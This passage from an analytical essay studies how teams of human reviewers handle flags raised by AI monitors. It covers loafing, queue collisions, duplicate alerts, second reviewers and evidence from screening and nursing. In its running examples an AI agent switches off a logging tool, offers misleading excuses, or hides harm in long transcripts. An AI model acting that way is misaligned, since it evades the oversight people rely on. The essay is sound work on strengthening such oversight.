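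When people play the game for money, small groups behave roughly as the theory predicts and large groups do much better than it predicts. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play it once, for a benefit of €10. When acting cost €5, 31% of people in groups of three volunteered and 67% of the groups had a volunteer, close to the predicted 30% and 65%. In groups of 15, the theory predicts that about 5% of people will volunteer and about half the groups will have no volunteer, but 20% volunteered and every group had one. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, but larger groups were less likely to end up without a volunteer. They could explain this by adding some randomness to how the theory models people's choices. If each person has a small chance of acting for reasons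 of their own, a big group will usually contain someone who does.

The experiment most like a review queue found no drop in individual volunteering as teams grew. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people through an online job platform to rate user comments for hate speech. After a first batch of 30 comments, they asked each worker to volunteer for a second. If at least one member of a team agreed, everybody in the team got a bonus of €0.90. Between 51% and 55% of workers volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Nearly all workers could recall their team's size, so they had not overlooked it.

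Workers in teams still volunteered less often than workers whose bonus depended only on their own choice, but the number of teammates had no measurable effect. Hillenbrand and colleagues think the purpose of the work explains this, because team size did matter when they told another set of workers that the extra ratings served no purpose beyond the bonus. Reviewers who believe their flags are important may therefore be less inclined to leave them to others than the theory suggests, though a queue full of false alarms could weaken that belief. The workers' willingness was also wasteful, since about 150 people in a team of 300 were prepared to do a job that needed one.

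### Students and trained staff

Trained staff might loaf less than these studies suggest. Most of the people who loafed in Berlin were students doing an unfamiliar task for less than an hour. In the chemical plant simulation, they received €15 or course credit. A student who misses a simulated fault loses nothing, whereas a professional reviewer may have to explain a missed case to a manager. Professionals also know their colleagues and may not want to let them down.

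Students in a laboratory know that someone is studying them, and Cymek expects that people who feel less observed at work could loaf more than the experiments suggest. Staff also have months to learn that a colleague is reliable, which might lead them to check less. In the plant, people with partners were already checking less by the end of 48 minutes, and no one knows where that decline would have stopped.

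Evidence from trained staff is mostly indirect. In interviews, nurses who check each other's drug doses have said that the second check can weaken each person's sense of responsibility, that people skip it when short of time, and that they tend to defer to senior colleagues. These are the nurses' impressions rather than measured effects. The consultancy Human Reliability (2024) describes a 2020 review by Koyama and colleagues, which found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer medication errors than single checking. Loafing could be one reason for the lack of a clear benefit, but the second nurse may also have skipped the check or already heard the first nurse's answer.

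In breast screening, where two radiologists often read the same mammogram, Cymek reports that some studies found slightly more cancers with two readers and others found no difference. In one study, second readers who could not see the first reader's result helped find marginally more cancers than those who could, with slightly more false alarms, which fits the Berlin results. But none of these studies recorded how long each radiologist looked at the images, so where a second reader added nothing, the cause could have been loafing or two careful readers missing the same cancer.

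## How can one queue produce both duplicated work and unread cases?

Reviewers who share a queue can leave much of it unread, even if they read every case carefully, when they choose cases without knowing what their colleagues have chosen. Some of them pick the same cases, and each duplicate review takes time that could have gone to an unread one. A short calculation gives the size of this effect.

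### Picking flags at random

The five reviewers in the earlier example each have time for 20 of the day's 100 flags. If they pick at random, without seeing each other's choices, each reviewer skips any given flag with probability 0.8. All five skip it with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so about 33 flags go unread on an average day.

The team has still done 100 readings, but they covered only 67 different flags, so 33 readings were repeats. About 41 flags had one reader, 20 had two, five had three, and perhaps one had four or more.

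The two 33s match because the team had exactly as many readings as flags. For any queue:

unread flags = flags − readings + repeats

In the overloaded queue described earlier, with 200 flags, 100 readings and 20 repeats, this gives the 120 unread flags.

Averages understate the risk. Each of the day's three serious flags has a one-in-three chance of going unread, so at least one goes unread on about 70% of days.

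With n flags and k reviewers who each pick m of them, the expected number of unread flags is n(1 − m/n)^k. If the total number of readings equals the number of flags, the unread share is (1 − 1/k)^k. This share is zero for one reviewer, 25% for two, 33% for five and 35% for ten, and it approaches about 37% (1/e) as the team grows. Most of the loss therefore appears once a few people share the work.

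Hiring more reviewers leaves fewer flags unread but adds repeated readings. If ten reviewers each read 20 flags at random, about 11 of the 100 would go unread, and 111 of the 200 readings would be repeats. Five reviewers could cover all 100 flags without repeats by dividing the list between them.

### Starting from the top of the same list

Reviewers rarely pick flags at random. A queue is usually sorted, such as by newest or most severe first, and people tend to start at the top. If all five reviewers do that without coordinating, they read the same 20 flags and leave 80 unread. Adding reviewers doesn't reduce the number left unread, because each new reviewer reads the same 20 flags.

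If the queue is sorted by severity and the monitor ranks well, leaving 80 flags unread is less of a problem than it sounds. All five reviewers will have read the three serious flags, whereas if they chose flags at random, they would miss one of the three on average. But the ranking is only an estimate, and nobody would read a serious flag that the monitor had placed 21st.

Reviewers duplicate less work in a live queue than in these examples, because a flag usually disappears once someone has closed it. Two reviewers can then read the same flag only if the second opens it before the first has closed it. To see how much this helps, suppose the five reviewers all take a flag at once, spend the same time on it, and then choose again from whatever remains, for 20 rounds. The table compares several ways of choosing.

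| How the five reviewers choose | Flags read | Flags unread |
|---|---|---|
| All work down the same list | 20 | 80 |
| Each takes one of the top two remaining flags at random | 39 | 61 |
| Three work from the top and two from the bottom | 40 | 60 |
| Each picks 20 flags at random at the start of the day | 67 | 33 |
| Each picks at random from the remaining flags | 95 | 5 |
| Each claims a flag before reading it | 100 | 0 |

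Removing closed flags cuts the number left unread from 33 to about five if reviewers choose at random, but it makes no difference if they all work from the top, because somebody is always still reading the top flag. So a team can waste most of its time even with a queue that updates instantly if everyone follows the same order.

Claims eliminate duplicate reviews only if reviewers make them before they start reading and everyone can see them. Coop, a review tool from the open-source safety software developer ROOST, enforces this by never giving two moderators the same job.

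### Collisions in Reddit's moderation queue

Volunteer moderators on Reddit work from a queue much like the one in the example. It collects posts and comments that users have reported or that automatic filters have held back. The moderators of each community share the queue and can take items in any order.

In *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 moderators who together look after more than 400 communities. All but four used the queue. Nearly three quarters (74.5%) had experienced a collision, in which two or more moderators work on the same report without knowing it, while 13.6% had not and the rest were unsure.

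Most moderators who had experienced collisions described them as rare or occasional, but many of those who experienced them often belonged to large teams in large communities. One moderator, whose team nearly always had a backlog, complained that "if we're both working on the same items, we're wasting time". As the arithmetic above shows, each repeated review during a backlog keeps another item waiting.

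Larger teams have more collisions partly because the number of pairs who can collide grows faster than the number of people. Two moderators make one pair, five make ten, and ten make 45. In *Overlapping mod actions*, a discussion among people who run online forums, a member of one team reports that overlaps became more common as the team added moderators. In one case, a moderator was editing offensive words out of a post while a colleague rejected the flag on it.

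Moderators often learn of a collision only from its side effects. One told Bajpai and Chandrasekharan that they had gone to ban a user and found that a colleague had already done it. Reddit shows when other moderators are active in the queue, but this moderator found the indicators too subtle and unreliable to be worth watching. The indicators also work only if the whole team uses the newer version of the site, and 53 of the 110 respondents still used the old one at least some of the time. AT Protocol's *Report-Based Moderation in Ozone* describes Ozone, a moderation tool that lists everyone viewing a report but refreshes the list only every 30 seconds. Two people who open a report within a few seconds of each other could both start reading before either name appears.

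Leaving the queue to look for context probably makes collisions more likely, because a colleague looking at the list in the meantime may think the item is untouched. More than 84% of respondents left to look for context at least sometimes, usually to read the surrounding conversation or check the user's history.

Some teams work around the problem without new software. Moderators refresh the page more often, work through the list backwards, or start in the middle. The table suggests that this helps, though two people who both work backwards will still duplicate each other's work. One moderator had built a team spread across time zones, so few members were in the queue at once.

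Disagreement about the right order may also prevent some collisions by accident. A little over half of the moderators who used the queue worked through it in sequence at least part of the time. Some took the newest reports first because those conversations were still going on, and others took the oldest first because it seemed fairer. Making everyone follow one sensible rule, such as oldest first, would remove this variety and could cause more collisions unless the team also used claims.

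The 74.5% is the share of moderators who had ever had a collision, not the share of reports that two people handled. It also depends on their memory. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan found the communities through people who had posted in forums about moderation, so their respondents may be more engaged than most moderators. The survey did not count unread reports, so it directly supports only the duplicated-work side of the calculation.

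Collisions over AI flags would waste more time than collisions between Reddit moderators and be harder to notice. One Reddit moderator could clear a queue of up to 150 items in under ten minutes, or about four seconds an item, so a typical collision there wastes little time. A long agent transcript might take an hour to review. Moderators can also notice a double ban, but when two reviewers both close a flag as harmless, there is nothing unusual to notice. If most flags are false alarms, most duplicate reviews will be hard to detect for this reason.

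### Shared queues in security operations centres

*How SOCs distribute cybersecurity alerts to avoid burnout* (Soldatov, 2022) cites a survey by the analyst firm Enterprise Strategy Group on how security teams divide their alerts. In 36% of organisations, all analysts worked from a common queue. Another 36% assigned analysts to particular kinds of threat, and 28% arranged them in tiers by skill and responsibility. Soldatov runs the security operations centre at Kaspersky, which sells security products, but the figures don't obviously favour its products.

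The 36% understates how common shared queues are. In a tiered centre, the first line processes every alert, so its analysts share a queue. The second line may share another. Soldatov adds that many centres combine tiers with specialists. Even a team that assigns alerts by threat type has a shared queue if two people cover the same type.

Tiers can also hide one analyst's work from another. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 analysts and managers. One of them said that tiered centres limit what analysts can see according to their tier. There may be good reasons for the limit, but a first-line analyst who can't see the second line's open cases could spend an hour on an incident that a senior colleague is already handling.

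Duplicate investigations seem to be widespread in these centres. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Devo* (2025), 84% of organisations in a survey said their analysts unknowingly investigated the same incidents several times a month or more, and 60% discovered such duplication at least once a week. The respondents were 200 managers and directors at American companies with at least 1,000 employees. The security data vendor Devo published the survey to promote what it calls an "alertless" approach, so it had a reason to look for trouble with alerts.

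Even if accurate, these percentages measure how many organisations have the problem, not how much work they lose to it. A centre that handles thousands of alerts a week and finds one duplicate investigation would count towards the 60%. On the other hand, managers can report only the duplicates that somebody noticed. The survey is decent evidence that accidental duplication is common among paid, trained staff with specialist software, but weak evidence of how much work it wastes.

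### Several flags for one event

Claims prevent two people from opening the same flag, but two flags can concern the same event. Suppose again that an AI agent switches off a logging tool. One monitor flags the agent's command, another flags the agent's explanation, and a security system raises an alert because the logs have stopped. Three reviewers each claim one. The queue shows no duplication, since each flag has one reviewer, but all three are investigating the same event.

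Fatakhov and Stern (2016), in *Duplicate Alerts Draining Security Analysts' Time*, measured duplicate alerts at one client of Siemplify, the security software vendor where they worked. Over three months, 33.7% of more than 9,500 alerts were exact duplicates of earlier ones, meaning that the same product had issued an alert with the same name, source and destination. The client gave each alert to whoever was free, so a repeat often went to an analyst who had never seen the original.

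Fatakhov and Stern describe this as a third of analysts' time lost, which assumes that a repeat takes as long as the original. Their estimate from working hours is lower, at a little over 190 hours, or 15–20% of a month's work. Even that percentage looks slightly high, because two analysts on duty around the clock work about 1,440 hours in a 30-day month, and 190 hours is 13% of that. The figures also come from one client of a company whose business was helping with such problems. Reviewing an exact duplicate isn't always wasted work, since the same alert may appear again if an attacker repeats an attempt or the first response failed to stop them.

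Their definition also doesn't cover the logging tool example, where three systems describe one event in three different ways. Software can easily match identical alerts, but to match different ones, somebody has to know that they concern the same machine or agent. Many security teams lack that knowledge. In the interviews by Kokulu and colleagues, about 70% of analysts and 60% of managers said they did not have a full view of the network they were defending, and five of the 18 interviewees were seriously concerned about masses of unfiltered and unconnected alert data.

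When a team is short of time, these hidden repeats leave other events unread. Suppose that monitors raise 150 flags about 100 events, with two flags for half of the events and one for the rest. Five reviewers read 100 of the flags, chosen at random, and no two reviewers read the same flag. They still read both flags for some events and none for about 22 others, although they have time to look at every event once. Grouping the flags by event before anyone claims them would reduce the number of unread events to zero.

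The unread events are mostly those with a single flag. In this example, a third of single-flag events go unread, compared with about 11% of events with two flags. This may be reasonable if several monitors tend to agree on the serious cases, but it is a poor result if only one monitor can detect the most dangerous behaviour.

Splitting up related flags also makes each one harder to judge. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) watched five junior analysts at a commercial security centre carry out 400 investigations. The researchers had replayed ten attacks into the centre's systems, producing 22 alerts. They gave all the alerts from one attack to the same analyst, reasoning that an attack can take place within a single shift. If a queue dealt alerts at random to five analysts, two alerts from the same attack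 would go to different people four times out of five.

Related alerts are an important part of the evidence. Kersten and colleagues recommend that an analyst first check whether an alert is relevant, then look for connected alerts, and only then study the machine's behaviour and the signs of an attack. Their earlier work found that the odds of classifying an alert correctly rose by 167% when analysts followed the whole procedure. It is unclear how much of that came from the second step. But the five analysts, when left to their own methods, often relied on assumptions and did not consider all the relevant evidence, so a queue that scatters related alerts makes an already neglected step harder.

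Some Reddit moderators use the way flags are grouped as information. The moderator who gave Bajpai and Chandrasekharan their paper's title advised newcomers to look for "patterns and clumps of alarms", because these probably mean a bigger fire. A reviewer has to see the whole list to notice a clump, so someone who receives flags one at a time, from software that prevents all collisions, may never learn that a clump existed.

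### Easy cases first

Reviewers who can choose their own cases don't choose evenly. Rob Malda, who helped design comment moderation at the technology site Slashdot, points out that "no court lets jurors select which cases they want", while almost every moderation system lets moderators do so. But Slashdot users, he writes in *Designing Community Jury Duty*, never knew when or where the site would call on them to moderate.

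Reviewers commonly take the easy cases first. A few of the moderators in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey did this, and one advised beginners to clear the obvious reports, then work from oldest to newest, giving severe ones priority. Quick decisions release harmless posts that a filter has held back, and they shorten the queue. This approach is sensible for someone who expects to finish the queue, but if the team never gets past the easy cases, the rest go unread.

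Suppose that 95 of the day's 100 flags are short transcripts and five are long ones that take four times as long to read. Reading everything would take as long as reading 115 short ones, and the team has time for 100. If the reviewers coordinate perfectly and start with the short ones, they finish all 95 and one long one, leaving four unread. If they start with the long ones, they leave 15 short ones unread. Starting with the short ones looks much better on coverage, at 96% against 85%.

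If long transcripts are no more likely than short ones to contain something serious, the team should read the short ones first, because it gets through more flags that way. But an agent that works for longer has more chances to do harm and more places in the transcript to hide what it did. If long transcripts are more than about four times as likely to be serious, reading them first finds more serious cases in the same time.

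The unread cases also accumulate. A team that leaves four long transcripts unread each day has 20 waiting after a five-day week. Reviewers keep taking new short flags first, so the long ones could wait indefinitely. Common performance measures may encourage this. Kokulu and colleagues found that security centres judge themselves by figures such as the number of incidents and the average response time, which don't account for severity. An analyst who took only simple cases would do well on both.

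A shared preference for easy cases also brings duplication back, much as a shared list does. Suppose 40 of the 100 flags in the earlier example look easy, though all 100 take equally long to read. Each of the five reviewers picks 20 of those 40 at random and ignores the rest. Together they read nearly all the easy flags, many of them several times, and none of the other 60. About 61 flags go unread, compared with 33 when the reviewers had no preference. Duplication increases as reviewers agree more closely about which cases they would rather read.

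Some people avoid hard cases out of caution. Moderators told Bajpai and Chandrasekharan that they sometimes skipped a report so that a colleague, perhaps a more experienced one, could deal with it. "Better to wait than to act too fast and regret it", one of them wrote. Some left a note or sent a message saying they had skipped the report, but others mentioned only skipping it.

Skipping a difficult flag is a reasonable decision for one person, but the flag can go unread if everyone does the same. If each of five reviewers skips it four times out of five, the chance that all of them skip it is 0.8^5, or about one in three, the same as under random choice. The true risk is probably higher, because the calculation assumes that they decide independently. A transcript that one reviewer avoids because it runs to 300 pages or is about virology is likely to put off the other four for the same reason.

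## When is a second reviewer worth the cost?

Once a team has stopped duplicating reviews by accident, it still has to decide which flags should get a second reviewer. Two reviewers usually catch more than one does, but how much more depends on how carefully each of them reads and whether they tend to miss the same things. The value of a second review also depends on what the reviewer would otherwise be doing. If the queue contains unread flags, they could read one of those instead.

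### The chance that both reviewers miss a case

Suppose a careful reviewer catches 80% of the serious cases they read. If a second reviewer is just as careful, and their misses are independent of the first reviewer's, both miss a case 20% of 20% of the time, or 4%, so the pair catches 96%.

Now suppose that each reviewer reads less carefully because the other is reading too, and each one's catch rate falls from 80% to 60%, a drop of a quarter, as in some of the Berlin experiments. Both miss 16% of cases, so the pair catches 84%. The team has doubled its readings and catches only four percentage points more than one reviewer working alone.

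Two reviewers' misses are also rarely unrelated. If an agent's plausible excuse fools one reviewer, it will probably fool the next. The correlation r measures this tendency. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the reviewers always miss the same cases. When each reviewer catches a share d of serious cases,

chance that both miss = (1 − d)² + r·d(1 − d)

The first term is the chance that two independent reviewers both miss. The second is the extra chance of a joint miss that comes from their similarity. It equals the covariance of their results (1 for a miss, 0 for a catch), which is r times the variance of one reviewer's result, d(1 − d). At r = 1 the formula reduces to 1 − d, the miss rate of a single reviewer, so the second reviewer adds nothing.

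| Each reviewer catches | Correlation of misses | The pair catches |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 96% |
| 80% | 0.25 | 92% |
| 60% | 0 | 84% |
| 60% | 0.25 | 78% |

In the last row, two people do slightly worse than one careful person. The drop in effort alone lowers the pair's detection rate by 12 points, compared with four for the correlation alone. With a correlation of 0.25, a pair beats one careful reviewer only if each member still catches about 62% of cases. These numbers are illustrative because nobody appears to have published values of d or r for people who review AI flags.

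If effort stays the same, the formula also gives the share of serious cases that only the second reviewer catches, d(1 − d)(1 − r). This share is largest when d is 50%. A second reviewer adds little on cases that nearly everyone catches or nearly everyone misses.

### A second look or a first look

The five reviewers in the running example have 100 flags and time for 100 readings. If all the flags look equally risky, reading each one once catches 80% of the serious cases. Reading half of them twice catches 96% of the serious cases in that half, which is 48% of the total. The team should therefore read every flag once before giving any of them a second reading.

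The answer can change when some flags look riskier than others. Say that an unread flag has a probability p of being serious. Reading it finds a serious case with probability p·d. Say that another flag started with a probability q and has already had one reader. A second reading finds something new only if the case is serious, the first reader missed it and the second reader catches it, which has probability q(1 − d)d. The second look is therefore the better use of time only if

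q / p > 1 / (1 − d)

If d is 0.8, a flag that somebody has already read should get a second review ahead of an unread flag only if it started out more than five times as risky. For example, a flag with a 10% chance of being serious has only about a 2% chance after a careful reviewer closes it, so an unread flag with a 3% chance should come first.

The threshold rises as reviewers get better, from 2.5 if they catch 60% to 20 if they catch 95%. It also rises when reviewers are correlated, because a similar reviewer is less likely to catch what the first one missed. At r = 0.25, it rises from 5 to 6.7.

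Suppose the monitor ranks flags well, so that on average the top 20 of the day's 100 flags contain two of the three serious cases and the other 80 contain one. A flag in the top group is then eight times as likely to be serious as one in the bottom group. If the team reads every flag once, it finds 2.4 serious cases a day. If it reads the top 20 twice, it has time for only 60 of the other 80, but it finds 2.52 a day, or about one more serious case every eight days. If the reviewers who share the top 20 relax and each catch only 60% of the serious cases there, the total falls to 2.28, which is worse than reading every flag once.

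Anthropic's researchers read about 50 of some 100,000 flags a week. If they catch 80% of serious cases, rereading one of the 50 is better than reading a new flag only if, before its first reading, it was more than five times as risky as the riskiest unread flag. That could be true if the filters rank flags very well, but Anthropic has not published enough to tell.

The rule treats every serious case as equally harmful and every reading as equally long. A team can correct for both by comparing how much harm each option is expected to prevent per hour of reading. Second readings are also useful even when they find nothing, because they show how often first readers miss something.

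### Who has to agree

Leaving out false alarms is a larger omission. So far, a case has counted as caught if either reviewer caught it, which implies that the team acts whenever one reviewer is suspicious. Under this rule, the team also acts on either reviewer's false alarms. Suppose that each reviewer catches 80% of serious cases and wrongly acts on 5% of harmless ones, and that all their mistakes are independent.

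| Rule for acting | Serious cases acted on | Harmless cases acted on |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 80% | 5% |
| Two reviewers, either can act | 96% | 9.8% |
| Two reviewers, both must agree | 64% | 0.3% |
| Three reviewers, majority decides | 90% | 0.7% |

Adding a second reviewer can make a team miss more serious cases. If both reviewers must agree before the team acts, it takes no action on 36% of serious cases, compared with 20% for a single reviewer. A majority vote of three reviewers does better than one reviewer on both counts, but it requires at least twice as much reading.

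Whether one reviewer can act alone should depend on the action. Either reviewer should be able to ask an engineer why an agent switched off its logging tool, because a false alarm wastes a few minutes. Most people would want both reviewers to agree before reporting a ChatGPT user to the police. A team could use both rules on the same flag, letting one reviewer pause the account but requiring two to make the report.

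### Detection varies with the task

The formulas so far use one value of d for every case. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) found that d can differ enormously between cases that look equally routine. They asked 36 people who knew some Python to write short functions with an AI coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. People found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%.

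The table gives the study's results for each defect. The third column is instead a calculation of what two people would have caught if they had worked independently and either could have raised the alarm.

| What the agent's code did wrong | One person caught it | Two would catch it | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged back-to-back classes into one | 8% | 16% | 4.1 |
| Dropped members who attended several classes | 25% | 44% | 4.1 |
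| Kept a machine's first status, not its latest | 33% | 56% | 4.0 |
| Kept the first request listed, not the earliest made | 45% | 70% | 4.3 |
| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 50% | 75% | 3.8 |
| Ignored refunds | 75% | 94% | 4.5 |

Across the six defects, pairs would catch 59% on average. An estimate based only on the average for one person, assuming independence, would be 63%. The gap exists because some defects are hard for everybody, so people's misses overlap even if they never meet. The gap is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.18, though the true figure is probably a little lower because, with only 11 or 12 people per defect, some of the spread between defects is luck. A team that hides reviewers' verdicts from each other should still expect some correlation.

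Adding reviewers would be a poor way to catch the hardest defect. If each reviewer has an 8% chance of finding it, 19 reviewers working independently would have about an 80% chance of catching it. A single test with two classes that share a boundary would expose it immediately.

Confidence was a poor guide to who needed a second reviewer. Of the people who missed a defect, 79% rated their confidence that the code met the requirements as 4 or 5 out of 5. A rule that reviewers should ask for a second opinion when unsure would not have sent most of these cases to a second reviewer. Time was a better guide, since people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others.

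Skill also mattered. Self-rated beginners resolved 17% of the defects, and self-rated advanced programmers resolved 57%. Two beginners working independently would resolve 31% between them, so one advanced programmer would resolve more than both. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

Dissanayake and colleagues also showed participants their results halfway through. The share of defects resolved rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Giving each first-half participant an independent partner would have raised the share from 28% to 48%, a similar gain. Practice may explain part of the improvement, and the study had no group that went without feedback. But a manager with money for a second reviewer might first try telling the current reviewers what they missed.

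These people were using the agent, not reviewing flags, and had no warning that a particular piece of code was suspicious. A reviewer who opens a flagged transcript knows roughly where to look and might do better. But the defects were small slips in short functions, and nobody had tried to hide them.

### Landau and Sagan on redundancy

In a 1969 article in Public Administration Review, the political scientist Martin Landau defended redundancy against reformers who regarded any overlap between government offices as waste. The article opens with an airliner that had a damaged rudder. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft to compensate. Landau concluded that overlapping parts can make a system more reliable than any one of them, provided they don't all fail together.

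In this story, different parts of the aircraft took over from the rudder, rather than an identical spare. A review team can have the same kind of overlap if one person reads the agent's explanation and another checks the server's own records. A misleading explanation then can't fool both of them. Two people who read the same explanation have less protection.

The best-known reply is Scott Sagan's *Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts told the US Congress that nuclear facilities needed more guards, and emergency efforts to add them began at once. Sagan argued that adding guards could make facilities less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, names the three mechanisms behind this effect as common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation.

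In a common-mode error, one cause defeats several parts of a system at once. That cause can be an added part, such as an extra guard who uses a key to steal. For reviewers of AI flags, the milder version is a high r. The more serious version is also possible, since each person added to a team that reads users' private conversations could leak them. Social shirking is the drop in d that the Berlin experiments measured.

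The formula doesn't include overcompensation, which is when people take more risks because they feel safer. For example, a company might give an agent access to more sensitive systems because two people now review its flags. If one reviewer caught 80% of serious cases and the pair catches 96%, serious cases would have to increase fivefold to cancel the benefit. If the pair catches only 84%, a 25% increase would cancel it.

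Ghaffarzadegan simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism can make things worse, but not how often it does so in practice. Landau and Sagan essentially agree on the arithmetic, but Landau's case depends on parts that fail independently, and Sagan argues that people often don't. Researchers have to measure whether they do in each setting, and have done so most thoroughly in medicine.

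### Mammograms

In double reading, two radiologists independently read a screening mammogram, and a consensus meeting or an arbitrator may decide if they disagree, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. This takes a great deal of expert time because nearly all the images are normal. Even with double reading, the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

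A third reader would not have found most of the remaining cancers. Interval cancers are those diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one. ecancer, a cancer news site, cites estimates that a radiologist could have spotted only 20–30% of them on the earlier mammogram. The others may not have appeared yet or may not have been visible on the image. AI review has a similar limit, because adding reviewers won't help find harm that left no trace in the transcript.

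The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether every mammogram needs two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each examination for risk. One radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The software also supported the radiologists in detecting cancers.

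| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in interval cancers could be chance, but the trial was designed to show only that the AI-supported process was no more than 20% worse, and it did. The rise in sensitivity is unlikely to be chance. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single radiologist. That implies 110 readings per 100 women, compared with 200 for double reading, a saving of 45%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the measured saving as 44.2%.

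The trial compared two radiologists with one radiologist who had help from software. It therefore can't separate the benefit of that help from the benefit of better sorting, and it doesn't show that the second radiologist was useless. An earlier study by Balta and colleagues comes closer to testing the sorting alone. According to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer imaging*, they compared single with double reading for mammograms that software had scored 1 to 7 out of 10. Single reading missed none of the cancers that screening had detected, and it cut the workload by about a third. This suggests that a second radiologist adds little on examinations that the software scores as low-risk.

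MASAI is probably the best evidence that an organisation can reserve second readings for risky cases without losing accuracy. It also suggests that a good AI system can do some of a second reader's work. But screening has two advantages that AI monitoring lacks. Every mammogram gets at least one reading, so the time saved on second readings wasn't needed for unread mammograms. Doctors also eventually learn about most of the cancers they missed, because the patients fall ill, whereas a company may never find out that it closed a flag by mistake. Doctors can therefore use the missed cancers to check whether the risk scores are reliable.

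### Medication doses

Double-checking drug doses has produced much less encouraging results. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a child receives them. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and Raban, 2021), observers followed 298 nurses at a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses, and recorded how each check took place. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

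The hospital's policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses almost always did one, but only 36 checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse had shared information that could influence the other, such as the dose they had calculated. The error rate was not significantly lower for doses that required a double check than for doses that didn't. The odds of an error were 11% lower, but the true effect could plausibly have been anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase.

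Hardly any independent checks took place, so this result doesn't count against them. A primed check pushes r in the formula towards 1, because a nurse who already has the answer is likely to accept it. A lack of independence may also explain why research on double-checking has been so inconclusive. A systematic review cited in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found that most studies comparing double with single checks had not defined or examined whether the checks were independent. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* points out that a completed double check on a form doesn't necessarily mean that two people thought about the dose, so hospital records don't show whether checks were independent either. Similarly, a queue that records two reviewers' names on a flag doesn't show whether both of them thought about it.

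Voluntary checks looked better. The policy left the choice to the nurses for 1,577 doses, and they double-checked about a quarter of them. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the double-checked doses, and the errors that did occur tended to be less serious. Perhaps nurses asked for help when something worried them, and their colleagues took such requests more seriously than a routine signature. The nurses who asked may also have been more careful in general. If they mostly asked about the riskiest doses, the real benefit would be larger than 29%. An observational study can't separate these explanations.

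Westbrook and colleagues found that a double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single checking. Together, these figures suggest roughly 124 hours of checking for each error prevented. This is only a rough estimate, because the studies come from different hospitals and may not have counted errors in the same way. Double-checking could still be worth that much time for a drug that can kill a child, but not for a vitamin.

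### Choosing which cases get several reviewers

*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that decides which Reddit reports need more than one moderator. The work starts from evidence that moderators on the same team often disagree. In one earlier study, two moderators who judged the same comment reached different verdicts 23% of the time, so the outcome for a user depends partly on which moderator opens the report. Volunteer teams don't have time to fix this by having a panel review every report.

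Venire uses a team's past decisions to predict how each moderator would vote on a new report. If it predicts that they would disagree, it recommends a panel. In one version of the design, the report stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and none of them can see the others' votes before casting their own. This avoids the primed checks that were so common in the children's hospital.

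In a simulation on a large collection of comments rated for toxicity, sending a third of cases to a panel made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them. With panels of three, that would take 1.7 readings per case instead of 3. On a smaller set, which paid raters judged against a real rule from the r/ChangeMyView community, Venire had to send 60% of cases to a panel, or 2.2 readings per case. The savings therefore depend on how predictable the disagreements are.

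Koshy and colleagues predicted disagreement to make decisions more consistent, but it can also help catch dangerous cases. Two equally skilled reviewers disagree about a serious case with probability 2d(1 − d)(1 − r), which is twice the gain from a second reviewer. So a model that predicts disagreement also finds the serious cases on which a second reading is most likely to help. It overlooks cases that every reviewer would miss, because they wouldn't disagree. In the coding study, two people would have disagreed about half the time over the "HIIT" defect, but only about 15% of the time over the merged classes. A tool like Venire would send the "HIIT" defect to a panel and probably leave the merged classes with one reviewer, who would miss them.

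Meta uses multiple reviewers for a different purpose, to avoid taking posts down by mistake. In January 2025 it announced that it would require several reviewers to reach a decision before removing a post in more cases than before. It had estimated that one or two in ten of its removals might be mistakes. Its rule resembles the "both must agree" row in the earlier table, which has very few false alarms but catches fewer genuine violations than a single reviewer. Meta accepted this tradeoff, citing free expression, and did not say how many reviewers it would require or for which posts.

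The rule also slows removals. Meta (2024) says it decides what people should review first by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the content is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Waiting for another reviewer does the most damage when a post ranks high on all three. For such posts, Meta could let one reviewer limit the spread while a colleague decides whether to remove the post.

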